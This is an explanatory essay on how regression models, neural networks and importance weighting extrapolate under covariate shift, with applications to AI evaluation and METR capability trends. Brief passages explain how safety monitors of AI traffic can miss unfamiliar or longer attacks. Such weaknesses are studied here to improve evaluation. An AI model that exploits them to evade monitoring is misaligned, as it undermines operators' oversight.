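| Quadratic | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The quadratic predicts best if the curve continues, and the tree predicts best if it flattens. The source data contain no information about which will happen. Suppose an evaluator gives probability $p$ to the curve continuing. A prediction $m$ then has expected squared error $p(4-m)^2+(1-p)(1-m)^2$, which is smallest at $m=1+3p$, so the best model is the one that predicts closest to that value. This is the tree for $p$ below 14%, the line from 14% to 47%, the ReLU network from 47% to 83%, and the quadratic above that.

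Noise in the data also affects the two flexible models' predictions differently. With 1,000 source systems and $\sigma=1$, a tree whose last leaf holds the top 100 systems has a standard error of 0.1 at $x=1$ and everywhere beyond. Suppose the last straight piece of a ReLU network rests on the same 100 systems. A line fitted to them alone predicts 2.9 on average at $x=2$. Its standard error there is 3.6, compared with 0.93 for the quadratic and 0.17 for a line fitted to all the data. The standard error of a real network would be somewhat smaller because neighbouring pieces meet at the kinks, but its slope at the edge still depends heavily on a few cases.

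### Straight lines away from the origin

A network with finitely many ReLU units must eventually become straight. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies how soon this happens. Its theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and squared-error loss in the *neural tangent kernel regime*, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a particular scale, and learns by gradient descent in infinitesimal steps. Training is then equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel. An infinitely wide network can have infinitely many kinks, so the argument that it must become straight after its last kink no longer applies.

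Take any direction $v$ and move outwards from the origin along the points $tv$. The theorem says that there is a constant slope $\beta_v$ such that, for any step $h>0$ and any tolerance $\epsilon$,

$$\left|\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right|<\epsilon$$

once $t$ is of order $1/\epsilon$. The departure from a straight line therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$. The slope depends on the source data and the direction, and the theorem doesn't say that it equals the target's slope at the edge of the data. The 3 in the table assumes that it does.

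Xu and colleagues also trained finite networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range explained more than 99% of the variation in every case, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable settings, the networks did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has kinks but is straight along every ray from the origin.

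A ReLU network can extrapolate badly even when the target is linear. In one dimension, it can have different slopes on either side of the origin, so positive inputs alone don't determine its predictions for negative ones. A linear regression through the origin with $d$ features needs only $d$ linearly independent, noise-free cases to recover the weights. For the network, Xu and colleagues prove exact recovery of the target when the data include $d$ perpendicular inputs and their $d$ opposites. With random samples, the network converges to the linear target everywhere if the source support contains a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, such as a cube around it. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some features were always positive or one never varied in the training data.

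Benchmark scores and demand ratings are never negative, so they fail the condition when used as raw features. Subtracting the averages from inputs and outcomes often helps because it moves the origin into the middle of the data, but it doesn't add missing combinations. If every long task in the source is also a coding task, the source has no data in the direction "long but not coding", and the network's slope along it could be almost anything.

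### When extrapolation can be exact

Rocha and colleagues propose a general criterion for exact extrapolation. The model must be able to express the true relation exactly (*representability*), and the source data must determine which of the expressible functions is the true one (*observability*). For a ReLU network, the first condition means that the true function consists of straight pieces, and the second that every kink lies inside the source data. The function $|x|$ satisfies both if the data include zero, and a trained network then extrapolates it with essentially no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth satisfies only the first if the data cover three teeth, because a network could represent all fifty but won't reproduce the 47 it has no data on.

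In the running example, $x^2$ fails the first condition. The version with a ceiling fails both, because no source case lies beyond the bend at $x=1$. The ReLU network's prediction of 3 is therefore wrong whichever of the two functions is the true one.

As with the ceiling, the source data alone can't show whether observability holds, because three observed teeth could be all there are or three of fifty. The criterion also doesn't cover whether training finds the right function. Belcak and Wattenhofer trained a single unit of the form $x+\sin^2(ax)$ on data generated by the same function with $a=1$, starting $a$ at random values between 0.7 and 1.3. The model could represent the function perfectly, but only a minority of runs found the correct frequency. The rest settled on nearby wrong values.

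Most evaluators also don't need exactness, since an approximation may be good enough a short way beyond the data. Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ on [−3,3] with GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models. A single GELU unit is flat on one side and slopes in a nearly straight line on the other, but a network usually mixes units facing both ways, so its output grows in both directions. Far from the data, the fitted network had slopes of 5.50 and −5.93, close to the parabola's slopes of ±6 at the edges of the fitted range. Between 3 and 6 it followed the parabola fairly well, but at $x=200$ it predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

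When the evaluator knows something about the true relation, they can build it into the inputs. For a quadratic relation, a ReLU network given $x^2$ as a feature only has to learn a linear relation. Belcak and Wattenhofer did something similar for repeating signals by training a population of small networks, each receiving the time modulo a guessed period. If the guess is right, every future time maps back to a point in a cycle the network has already learned. These populations beat architectures designed for extrapolation. This approach depends on the knowledge being correct. In the ceiling version of the running example, adding the feature $x^2$ moves the network's prediction from 3 to 4, further from the truth.

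### Reversion to a constant

Networks with high-dimensional inputs often behave differently, with predictions that move towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily a small separate classifier could tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The constant was usually close to the *optimal constant solution*, the single prediction that gives the lowest average training loss if the model ignores its input. Under squared error this is the average source outcome, and under log loss it is the frequency of each class in the source.

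Their explanation is that the weights in each layer respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs occupy. Unfamiliar inputs have a smaller component in those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants, such as $b_j$ and $c$ in the formula above, dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal to zero at a late layer, the output was close to the optimal constant. Some of their networks predicted a variance as well as a mean, and the variance rose with unfamiliarity, so unfamiliar inputs don't simply shrink all outputs.

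This is consistent with the ReLU theorem because the two results concern different kinds of movement. Without constant terms, a ReLU network satisfies $f(tx)=t\,f(x)$ for every $t>0$, so its output grows in proportion to $t$ along any ray. An unfamiliar photograph usually lies in a different direction from familiar ones, at a similar distance from the origin, rather than farther along the same ray. The slope $\beta_v$ in that new direction can be close to zero. The output then stays near the constant at ordinary distances, although it would still grow if someone kept scaling the input up. The running example has only one feature, and $x=2$ lies in the same direction as the source data, so this effect doesn't bring the prediction back to 1/3.

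Rocha and colleagues add that many practical networks have layers that normalize internal values, and that classifiers convert their scores into probabilities, which can't grow without limit. But these probabilities can still go to 0 or 1. They cite a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from the data. Kang and colleagues themselves found exceptions to reversion, including adversarial inputs (inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network), and say they can't yet characterize when reversion will occur.

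Where a network does revert to a constant prediction, the evaluator can influence what that constant is. Kang and colleagues set up a ten-class task in which a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. The optimal constant prediction of these rewards is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. A network trained to predict the rewards abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because no training image had "abstain" as its correct label.

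The same reasoning suggests a risk for monitors. A monitor trained on equal numbers of attacks and innocent requests would revert to a 50% probability of attack on unfamiliar inputs, and an operator might well investigate those inputs. One trained on natural traffic with one attack in 10,000 would revert to 0.01%, so unfamiliar attacks would pass. The 0.01% is calibrated only if attacks are as rare among unfamiliar inputs as in the training traffic.

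### More parameters than data

Large networks often have more parameters than training cases and can fit the source outcomes exactly, including the noise. This is called *interpolation*, and it can be harmless. In linear regression with more features than cases, many settings of the weights fit perfectly, and the standard choice is the one with the smallest squared length. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) summarizes the conditions that Bartlett and colleagues found for *benign overfitting*, in which such a fit still predicts well. A small number $k$ of major directions must hold most of the variation in the inputs and the signal, and there must be far more minor directions than cases, each with little variation. The fit then spreads the noise thinly over the minor directions, where it hardly affects new predictions.

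A shift can bring this hidden noise out. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, assumed that source and target have the same principal axes, and that the target multiplies the variance by $\alpha$ in the major directions and by $\beta$ in the minor ones. Up to constant factors and for noise of variance 1, the variance of the predictions is then

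$$\alpha\,\frac{k}{n}+\beta\,\frac{n}{R}$$

where $R$ is the effective number of minor directions. The first term is the usual cost of estimating $k$ weights, and the second is the cost of the noise stored in the minor directions.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 10 major directions and 100,000 equal minor ones. Without a shift, both terms are 0.01. If the minor directions vary a hundred times as much in the target, the second term becomes 1 and the total grows about fiftyfold. With ten million minor directions, the same shift would only double the total, from about 0.01 to 0.02. Adding minor directions therefore protects against shifts in those directions, but not against shifts in the major ones, because the first term doesn't depend on $R$.

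Mallinar and colleagues observed this pattern with interpolating linear classifiers on small photographs. Adding pixel noise to the test images increased variation in the minor directions and lowered accuracy. Blurring the images removed variation and made accuracy higher than on the originals. Neural networks showed the pattern only when their inputs had more dimensions than there were training cases. With fewer input dimensions, both kinds of shift raised the error, however wide the network was. A large parameter count alone is therefore no reason to expect benign overfitting. An assessor with 19 features and thousands of questions is far from meeting the conditions of these theorems, even if it is a huge network.

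Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, drop the assumption of common axes. They prove that overfitting stays benign if the target's overall variance in the minor directions is similar to the source's or smaller. If the target's variance there is much larger, the excess error of ridge regression in some cases falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$. In these cases, the error of *principal component regression*, which keeps only the major directions of the source, still falls as $1/n$, provided that nearly all the signal lies in those directions. Cutting the error tenfold then takes ten times as much data, instead of at least a hundred times as much with ridge regression.

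Other results favour the larger model. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) studied networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training fits only the output weights. They assumed normally distributed inputs and a linear truth with noise, and let the numbers of cases, inputs and hidden units grow in proportion. They call a shift harder if it moves the target's variation towards directions in which the source varied little. They prove that adding hidden units never increases the bias when source and target have the same overall scale. Without a ridge penalty, the variance peaks where the network has just enough units to fit the training data exactly. Past that point, adding units never increases the variance or widens the gap in error between a harder shift and an easier one.

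In the same regime, target error is an exact linear function of source error as the number of units changes, with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts. Tripuraneni and colleagues relate this to Recht and colleagues' finding that each percentage point of accuracy gained on a standard image test set tended to go with a gain of 1.7 points on a newly collected version. The linear relation does not hold for networks too small to interpolate, and other results can fail when source and target differ in overall scale.

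The ridge penalty again depends on which data the evaluator uses to tune it. Under hard shifts, the target error rose and then fell as units were added when the penalty was tuned on the source, but not when it was tuned on the target. The two penalties converge for networks much larger than the dataset, and in the limit the best penalty doesn't depend on the shift. This assumes that the true weights are of similar size in every direction, the same assumption that made source tuning safe for ordinary ridge regression.

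Some evaluators have a few target outcomes and can continue training on them. Kim and colleagues analyse a model that fits the source cases exactly and is then adjusted as little as possible until it fits the target cases exactly. Compared with using the target cases alone, this can reduce bias but always adds variance. Suppose there are 1,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance, 500 source cases and 100 target cases, and the true target weights have squared length 1 and differ from the source weights by a vector of squared length 0.2. By the paper's formulas, using the source data lowers the squared bias from 0.90 to 0.54 but adds variance equal to about 0.9 times the source noise variance. The source data therefore reduce the total expected squared error only if that noise variance is below about 0.4.

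### Are simple models safer?

Tang and colleagues and Tripuraneni and colleagues make different assumptions about the signal, which is why their results seem to support opposite advice. Tang and colleagues assume the signal lies in the major directions, so a simple model that drops the minor ones loses almost none of it. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume it is spread evenly over all directions, so a smaller model loses some of it.

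The comparison of the line and the quadratic showed that, for least squares, covariate shift doesn't change whether a single extra term is worth including. It can, however, change the choice between two models that differ in several directions. Omitting a direction with true weight $b$, source spread $s$ and target spread $t$ adds $tb^2$ of squared bias, while including it adds $t\sigma^2/(ns)$ of variance.

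Suppose the larger model adds two directions, each with source spread 1, and let $\sigma^2/n=0.01$. The first has $b^2=0.03$ and the second has no effect on the outcome. On the source, including both adds 0.02 to the error and omitting both adds 0.03, so the larger model is slightly better. If the second direction varies ten times as much in the target, including both adds 0.11 and omitting both still adds 0.03, so the simple model is much better. If the first direction varies ten times as much instead, omitting both adds 0.30 and including both adds 0.11, so the simple model is much worse. The simple model is therefore safer when the target varies more in directions that don't affect the outcome. Unlabelled target inputs are enough to identify the directions that vary more, but determining which of them affect the outcome requires outcome data.

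Outside the support, the number of parameters is an even poorer guide. At $x=2$, a tree with hundreds of leaves extrapolates the least and a three-parameter quadratic the most, with the two-parameter line in between. An evaluator can fit several forms of model and compare their predictions at the target inputs. Predictions of 1, 1.83, 3 and 4 from models that agree on the source data are a clear sign that the data don't determine the answer. Agreement among models of the same form is much weaker evidence, because they extrapolate in the same way. Rocha and colleagues tested ensembles of separately trained networks on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. Far from the data, the ensembles made confident but wrong predictions where the correct formula, fitted to the same data, would have been right.

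## Reweighting old data to resemble new data

An evaluator who has target inputs but no target outcomes can use *importance-weighted fitting*, which keeps the form of the model but changes how much each source case counts in the fit. This makes the regressor more accurate where target inputs are common, but the fit then depends on fewer cases.

### From target risk to a weighted fit

Under covariate shift, the average loss over the target equals the average over the source with each loss multiplied by its importance weight $w(x)$. The evaluator can estimate this weighted average from $n$ source cases and pick the regressor that makes the estimate smallest. For a linear model with squared error, this gives

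$$\hat\beta_w=\arg\min_b\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\big(y_i-x_i^\top b\big)^2=(X^\top WX)^{-1}X^\top Wy$$

where $W$ is a diagonal matrix holding the weights.

In the running example, outcomes follow $x^2$ plus noise and the source scores are spread evenly over [0,1]. Suppose the target has density $2x$, so high-scoring systems are more common. The weight is then $2x$, and a system scoring 0.9 counts nine times as much as one scoring 0.1. With plentiful data, weighting changes the fitted line from $x-1/6$ to $1.2x-0.3$. The fitted line's approximation error, the mean squared gap between the line and the curve over the target, falls from 1/180 to 1/300.

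The usual measure of what this costs is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals $n$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single case dominates. For large $n$ it is $n/E_s[w^2]$, or $0.75n$ in this example. If the target density is $10x^9$, so that about two thirds of the target systems score above 0.9, it falls to $0.19n$. The benefit is also larger, because the approximation error falls from 0.0117 to 0.0001. At $x=2$ no weight exists, since the source density there is zero.

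### What the weights assume

Weighting recovers the target average only if $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in source and target, the source covers every input that occurs in the target, and the weights are known. Each assumption can fail when a developer deploys an AI system.

Suppose an assistant misbehaves in 1% of coding conversations and 0.1% of all others, and the share of coding conversations rises from 20% to 60%. Weighting the old coding conversations by 3 and the others by 0.5 correctly raises the forecast misbehaviour rate from 0.28% to 0.64%. If the developer also rewrites the system prompt and this halves the rate in coding conversations, the true rate is 0.34%. The unweighted forecast of 0.28% is then much closer than the weighted one, because the effects of the two changes nearly cancel and weighting accounts for only the first. Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 were exposed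 to the same problem, because their simulated tools differed from the real ones and no weighting of conversations corrects for that.

Weighting can't make up for cases missing from the source, such as the long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' tests, and it works badly when such cases are rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 source prompts is long, but half of target prompts are. Each long prompt then gets a weight of 5,000 and each short one about 0.5. A sample of 100,000 source prompts contains about ten long ones and, after weighting, has an effective sample size of about 40.

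A smaller sample can hide the problem. With 5,000 prompts, there is a 61% chance that none is long. All the weights are then equal, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 5,000. The average weight is a better warning if the evaluator knows the densities, because it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.5.

Evaluators usually have to estimate the weights. Lei and colleagues suggest labelling source inputs 0 and target inputs 1, in equal numbers, and regressing the label on the input. The ideal fit is $\alpha(x)=p_t(x)/(p_s(x)+p_t(x))$, so the weight is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. This needs no outcomes, so a developer could do it with logs of old and new conversations. But an $\alpha$ of 0.9 gives a weight of 9 and an $\alpha$ of 0.99 gives 99, so small errors in $\alpha$ change the weight most for the cases with the most influence. Before release, the new model has no traffic to label.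 The developer can use its predecessor's traffic instead, but the weights will be wrong if the new model attracts different users. Weighted recalibration and weighted conformal prediction share these assumptions because they use the same ratio to adjust probabilities and prediction intervals.

### When weighting pays

Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied this question in *Improving Predictive Inference under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function* (2000). According to Gogolashvili and colleagues' summary, he showed that ordinary maximum likelihood converges to the truth without weights if the model is well-specified; if it isn't, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the source, while the weighted fit converges to the best one for the target.

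Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, derive the large-sample variance of weighted linear regression, which shows how much precision is lost by weighting when it isn't needed. Suppose the true relationship in the running example were a straight line. With target density $2x$, weighting would raise the variance of the predictions, averaged over the target, from $2\sigma^2/n$ to $2.4\sigma^2/n$, equivalent to discarding a sixth of the data. With target density $10x^9$, the variance would rise from $3.1\sigma^2/n$ to $8.3\sigma^2/n$, equivalent to discarding more than 60%.

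When the truth is $x^2$, the evaluator has to compare this extra variance with the smaller approximation error. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 gives intermediate choices. The weight becomes $w(x)^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now an exponent and not a ridge penalty. At $\lambda=0$ the fit is unweighted, at $\lambda=1$ it is fully weighted, and in between the weights are flattened towards 1. Zhang and colleagues credit this form to Sugiyama and colleagues (2007), and one rule for choosing $\lambda$ to Shimodaira. For target density $2x$, the options are:

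| Fit | Limit with plentiful data | Approximation error on target | Variance, in units of $\sigma^2/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, $\lambda=0$ | $x-0.17$ | 0.0056 | 2 |
| Line, $\lambda=1/2$ | $1.11x-0.24$ | 0.0038 | 2.13 |
| Line, $\lambda=1$ | $1.2x-0.3$ | 0.0033 | 2.4 |
| Quadratic, unweighted | $x^2$ | 0 | 3 |

Using the square root of the weights achieves 80% of the possible reduction in approximation error and adds a third of the variance that full weighting adds. Of the three lines, the unweighted one is best when $n$ is below about $74\sigma^2$, the half-weighted one between about $74\sigma^2$ and $600\sigma^2$, and the fully weighted one above that. The best exponent therefore depends on the noise, the sample size and the size of the misfit, and the misfit is hard to know in advance. Shimodaira chooses the exponent $\lambda$ with a rule similar to the Akaike information criterion,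 which penalizes complexity. Sugiyama and colleagues instead use cross-validation with weighted errors.

The fully weighted line and the quadratic both beat the unweighted line when $n>180\sigma^2$. They share this threshold because the weight $2x$ is linear in $x$, which makes the weighted line equal to the unweighted line plus a fixed correction multiplied by the curvature estimated from the data. Weighting and adding the quadratic term therefore depend on the same noisy estimate. Above the threshold, the quadratic also beats the fully weighted line, so an evaluator who can identify the missing term should add it when there are enough data. Weighting is more useful when the evaluator suspects that the model is wrong but doesn't know what is missing, or has to keep the model simple.

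### Weighting flexible models

Shimodaira's distinction also applies to flexible models. Gogolashvili and colleagues study *kernel ridge regression*, which predicts with a weighted sum of kernel functions, as a Gaussian process does, and penalizes complicated fits. Some kernels, including the Gaussian, can approximate practically any function as closely as required. With enough data and a suitable penalty, models using these kernels can do without importance weights inside the source's support. Linear kernels, polynomial kernels and kernels built from a fixed number of random features can't approximate such a wide range of functions. Additive kernels, which add up separate functions of each feature, miss interactions between features. A model restricted in one of these ways can remain misspecified however much data it gets, and then it needs importance weights to reach the best approximation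 for the target.

Large weights also slow learning. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that the typical error of the weighted fit falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$ if the weights are bounded, the kernel has finitely many dimensions, and the true function is about as rough as their theorem allows. If the weights can instead be arbitrarily large but their moments are limited, the guaranteed rate is only $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the guaranteed error takes sixteen times as much data rather than four times. Clipping the largest weights can improve the rate if the evaluator chooses the cut-off well.

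Weights may have no effect on models that fit the source data perfectly. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that a weighted kernel fit is equivalent to an unweighted one with a separate ridge penalty for each case, proportional to $1/w(x_i)$. As the overall penalty goes to zero, these penalties all vanish and the fit passes through every source outcome, whatever the weights. This may be related to a result from Byrd and Lipton (2019), who trained a deep network with different weights for different classes. The weights affected the classifier early in training, but their effect faded once the network had separated the classes.

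### Why many features make weighting harder

Each feature that differs between source and target makes the weights more uneven. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that adding a feature can never raise the effective sample size in the large-sample limit. If $d$ independent, normally distributed features all shift by $\delta$ standard deviations, then

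$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}=e^{-d\delta^2}$$

With $\delta=0.5$, the effective sample size is 78% of the actual sample for one feature, 8% for ten, and 0.005% for forty, or 45 effective cases out of a million. It would also be 0.005% if a monitor's input consisted of 1,000 independent activations and each shifted by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

The loss is the same whether or not the features affect the outcome. Maia Polo and Vicente simulated outcomes that depended on only one feature and trained decision trees on a million cases with exact weights. The error on the target still rose as they added irrelevant features.

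They then tested weighting on ten public datasets, each used once for regression and once for classification. They padded the smaller datasets with noise to 32 features, and split each dataset into source and target so that the effective sample size was below 1% of the source. From 7,200 such splits, they kept the 75 for each dataset in which training on target data would have helped most. There was therefore a lot of error for weighting to correct, but very few effective cases to train on. In 19 of the 20 tests, trees trained with the true weights had a higher average error than trees trained without weights. On the California housing data, weighting raised the mean squared error by 50%.

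Estimated weights usually did worse than no weights, but they did better than the true weights in 19 of the 20 tests. A likely reason is that Maia Polo and Vicente estimated them with a penalized classifier, which tends to produce less extreme weights. Raising weights to a power below 1 has a similar effect.

Maia Polo and Vicente recommend selecting features before weighting. Trees with selected features and estimated weights had a lower average error than the unweighted trees in 15 of the 20 tests. But they didn't test selected features without weights, so the gain may come partly or entirely from removing noise features. They acknowledge that dropping features can also violate the assumption that the conditional relation stays the same. Suppose a monitor misses long attacks more often than short ones, and an evaluator estimates its miss rate by weighting conversations by topic alone. If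 attacks become longer, the miss rate within each topic rises, and the weights can't correct for this.

### Shrinking the weighted fit

An evaluator can also accept the weights and reduce the variance afterwards. Lei and colleagues look for the *minimax linear estimator*, which has the smallest worst-case target error of all estimators that are linear in the source outcomes. The worst case is over all true weight vectors up to a given length.

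When the model is well specified and the source and target share principal axes, the solution multiplies the ordinary least squares weight along each axis by $1-\kappa/\sqrt t$, or by zero if that is negative, where $t$ is the target spread along that axis and $\kappa$ is a tuning constant. It therefore shrinks weights most along axes where the target varies little, regardless of how much the source varies. With $\kappa=0.1$, it would keep 90% of the weight on prompt length in the earlier monitor example, where ridge kept 9%. It would also keep most of the noise in that weight, which ridge would have reduced.

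Lei and colleagues prove that, with shared axes, this estimator's worst-case error is at most 25% above the lowest any method can achieve. They also construct a case in which ridge regression, even with its best penalty, does worse than the minimax estimator by a factor that grows as the fourth root of the number of features. Both results concern worst-case error, and ordinary ridge is still best on average under the normal model discussed earlier.

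For a misspecified model, they apply the shrinkage to the importance-weighted fit. They tested this on simulated outcomes from a small ReLU network with 50 features, fitting a linear model to 2,000 source cases. Weighting improved on ordinary least squares, but ridge regression without weights did better than weighting alone because the weights added so much variance. Weighting followed by minimax shrinkage did best. They had 500 labelled target cases for validation, which many evaluators would not have.

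### Averaging over exponents

Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a single exponent by fitting linear models with $\lambda=0, 0.1, \dots, 1$ and averaging the coefficients. In the running example, an equal mix of the unweighted and fully weighted lines achieves three quarters of the reduction in approximation error with a quarter of the extra variance. At $n=180\sigma^2$, this mix is slightly better than using $\lambda=1/2$.

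Choosing the proportions of the mix normally requires target outcomes. Zhang and colleagues instead use the predictions of the fully weighted fit, because these predictions are nearly unbiased. Wang similarly used a lightly penalized model to choose a ridge penalty. Zhang and colleagues' criterion measures how far the averaged fit is from the fully weighted one over the target inputs. Minimizing this distance alone would always select full weighting, so they add a penalty for the noise that the two fits share. A penalty factor of 2 makes the criterion an approximately unbiased estimate of target error, up to a constant. A factor of $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of source inputs or target inputs, whichever is smaller, favours the unweighted fit more strongly.

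They prove that, if the model is misspecified and the weights are bounded, the error of the average approaches that of the best possible mix. If the model is correct and the penalty factor grows with the sample size, the mix concentrates on exponents near zero. This second result doesn't cover the fixed factor of 2.

In their main simulation, the model was linear in six features, while the true relationship also included two cubic terms and an interaction. The source samples had 50 to 200 cases. Unweighted fitting did well when data were few and noisy, and stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell. The average with the $\log n$ penalty remained competitive throughout. The shifts were severe for such small samples. By the formula for normal distributions, the effective sample size was about 14% of the actual size under the milder shift and 9% under the stronger one. For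 a sample of 50, that is about seven and five cases respectively, to fit a model with seven coefficients.

Zhang and colleagues also predicted the birth weights of American babies born in 2024 from records of births in 2016, using features such as the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each sample size. Each repetition used 1,000 unlabelled births from 2024 to estimate the weights for the 2016 records, and another 1,000 births from 2024 for testing. The table shows the average amount by which each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same repetition, in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

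| Method | 50 source cases | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, $\log n$ penalty | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| One exponent, chosen by weighted cross-validation | 1.10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| No weighting | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Full weighting | 1.42 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

At every sample size, averaging did best and full weighting did worse than no weighting. Clipping the weights at their 90th percentile barely helped. But the differences are small in absolute terms. With 200 source cases, averaging improved on no weighting by about 0.0004 squared kilograms, the square of 19 grams. The theory covers only linear models with squared error, so it doesn't yet apply to assessors and monitors fitted by log loss.

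## Extrapolating from the past to the future

Importance weights require inputs from the target data, and an evaluator predicting next year has none. Zhang and colleagues could reweight their 2016 birth records only because they also had records from 2024. Forecasting from past data alone raises two separate problems.

Extrapolating to the future poses two problems. In the first, time is an input, as when an evaluator plots capability scores against release dates, fits a curve and reads off its value a year ahead. Every future date lies outside the range of the data, so the forecast depends on the form of the curve. In the second, time is only the order in which data arrive. A monitor fitted to January's conversations doesn't use the date, but in June it scores conversations from different users about different subjects. Most of these inputs may still resemble the training data, though their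 mix, or their relation to the outcome, may have drifted. Adding the date as a feature turns the second problem into the first. A linear model would then continue any past trend, while a random forest would treat all future dates like the most recent dates in its training data.

### Testing on later data

Cross-validation with random splits hides both problems. If an evaluator shuffles two years of cases and holds out a fifth of them, the fitting data will include cases from the same week as almost every held-out case, so the test measures how well the regressor predicts cases from a period it has already seen.

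Cross-validation can understate forecast error when a system drifts. Suppose a system's failure rate changes each month by an independent random step with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the evaluator can measure each month's rate exactly. For a held-out month in the middle of the record, the best guess is the average of the months on either side, and its error has variance $\tau^2/2$. For a month $h$ months in the future, the best guess is the latest value, and its error has variance $h\tau^2$. A forecast one year ahead therefore has 24 times the error variance that cross-validation gives. Holding out random cases instead of whole months makes the test even easier, because the fitting data then include other cases from the same month.

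With a fitted trend, the distortion comes from leverage. Even if the true trend is straight, a straight line's forecast one full period after the end of the data ($x=2$ in the running example) has fourteen times the noise variance of a typical prediction within the period.

*Rolling-origin testing* imitates how people use forecasts. The evaluator picks a past date, called the origin, fits the regressor using only the data available then, and measures its error at the lead time of interest. They then move the origin forward and repeat. The fitting data can include everything before the origin (an expanding window) or only a fixed recent stretch (a sliding window). The evaluator must also choose settings such as the ridge penalty without using data from after the origin. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, note that an earlier method for extrapolating the parameters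 of language models relied on labelled data from the future to choose its settings. Extrapolation did worse when they allowed only past data.

The available data usually allow only a few rolling-origin tests. With at least one year for fitting and a lead of one year, five years of data give only four tests that don't overlap. These tests also measure only how well a method performed under past changes, which may have been milder than the next one.

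### How much of the past to use

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known trend in AI capability. It measures a system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on 228 tasks. If horizons grow exponentially, their logarithms plotted against release date form a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR published doubling times for three starting years. The table applies each to 320 minutes, METR's January estimate of the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

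| Data since | Doubling time | Horizon after one more year | After two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,611 hours |

After two years, the forecasts from the longest and shortest windows differ by a factor of 23. One is less than two working weeks and the other is about forty. The starting value is also uncertain, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. On a logarithmic scale that uncertainty stays constant, while the gap caused by the different slopes grows every year.

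The length of the window is a choice between bias and variance. Let $\sigma$ be the scatter of individual models around the trend, measured in doublings, and let $m$ be the number of models released per year. By the leverage formula for a straight line, a forecast $h$ years after the end of a window of $L$ years has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{mL}\left[1+12\left(\frac12+\frac hL\right)^2\right]$$

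A longer window lowers this variance. But if growth is accelerating, so that the number of doublings per year rises by $c$ each year, the line has roughly the slope of the middle of the window and is already out of date at the end. Its forecast is then too low by

$$\frac c2\left(h^2+hL+\frac{L^2}{6}\right)$$

doublings, and this bias grows with $L$. The next table combines the two into a typical error for a forecast one year ahead, with five models per year and a scatter of half a doubling.

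| Window | No acceleration | $c=0.1$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 2 years | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| 3 years | 0.39 | 0.48 | 1.43 |
| 7 years | 0.21 | 0.83 | 4.05 |

The seven-year window is best if growth is steady, but if growth accelerates quickly, it is off by 4.05 doublings, a factor of 17. The two-year window is never much worse than the best one. METR's three doubling times correspond to 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings per year, which looks like fast acceleration and favours a short window. However, an analyst who picks the starting year after looking at the graph tends to pick one that makes recent growth look unusual, and the formulas don't account for that.

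In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of that year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

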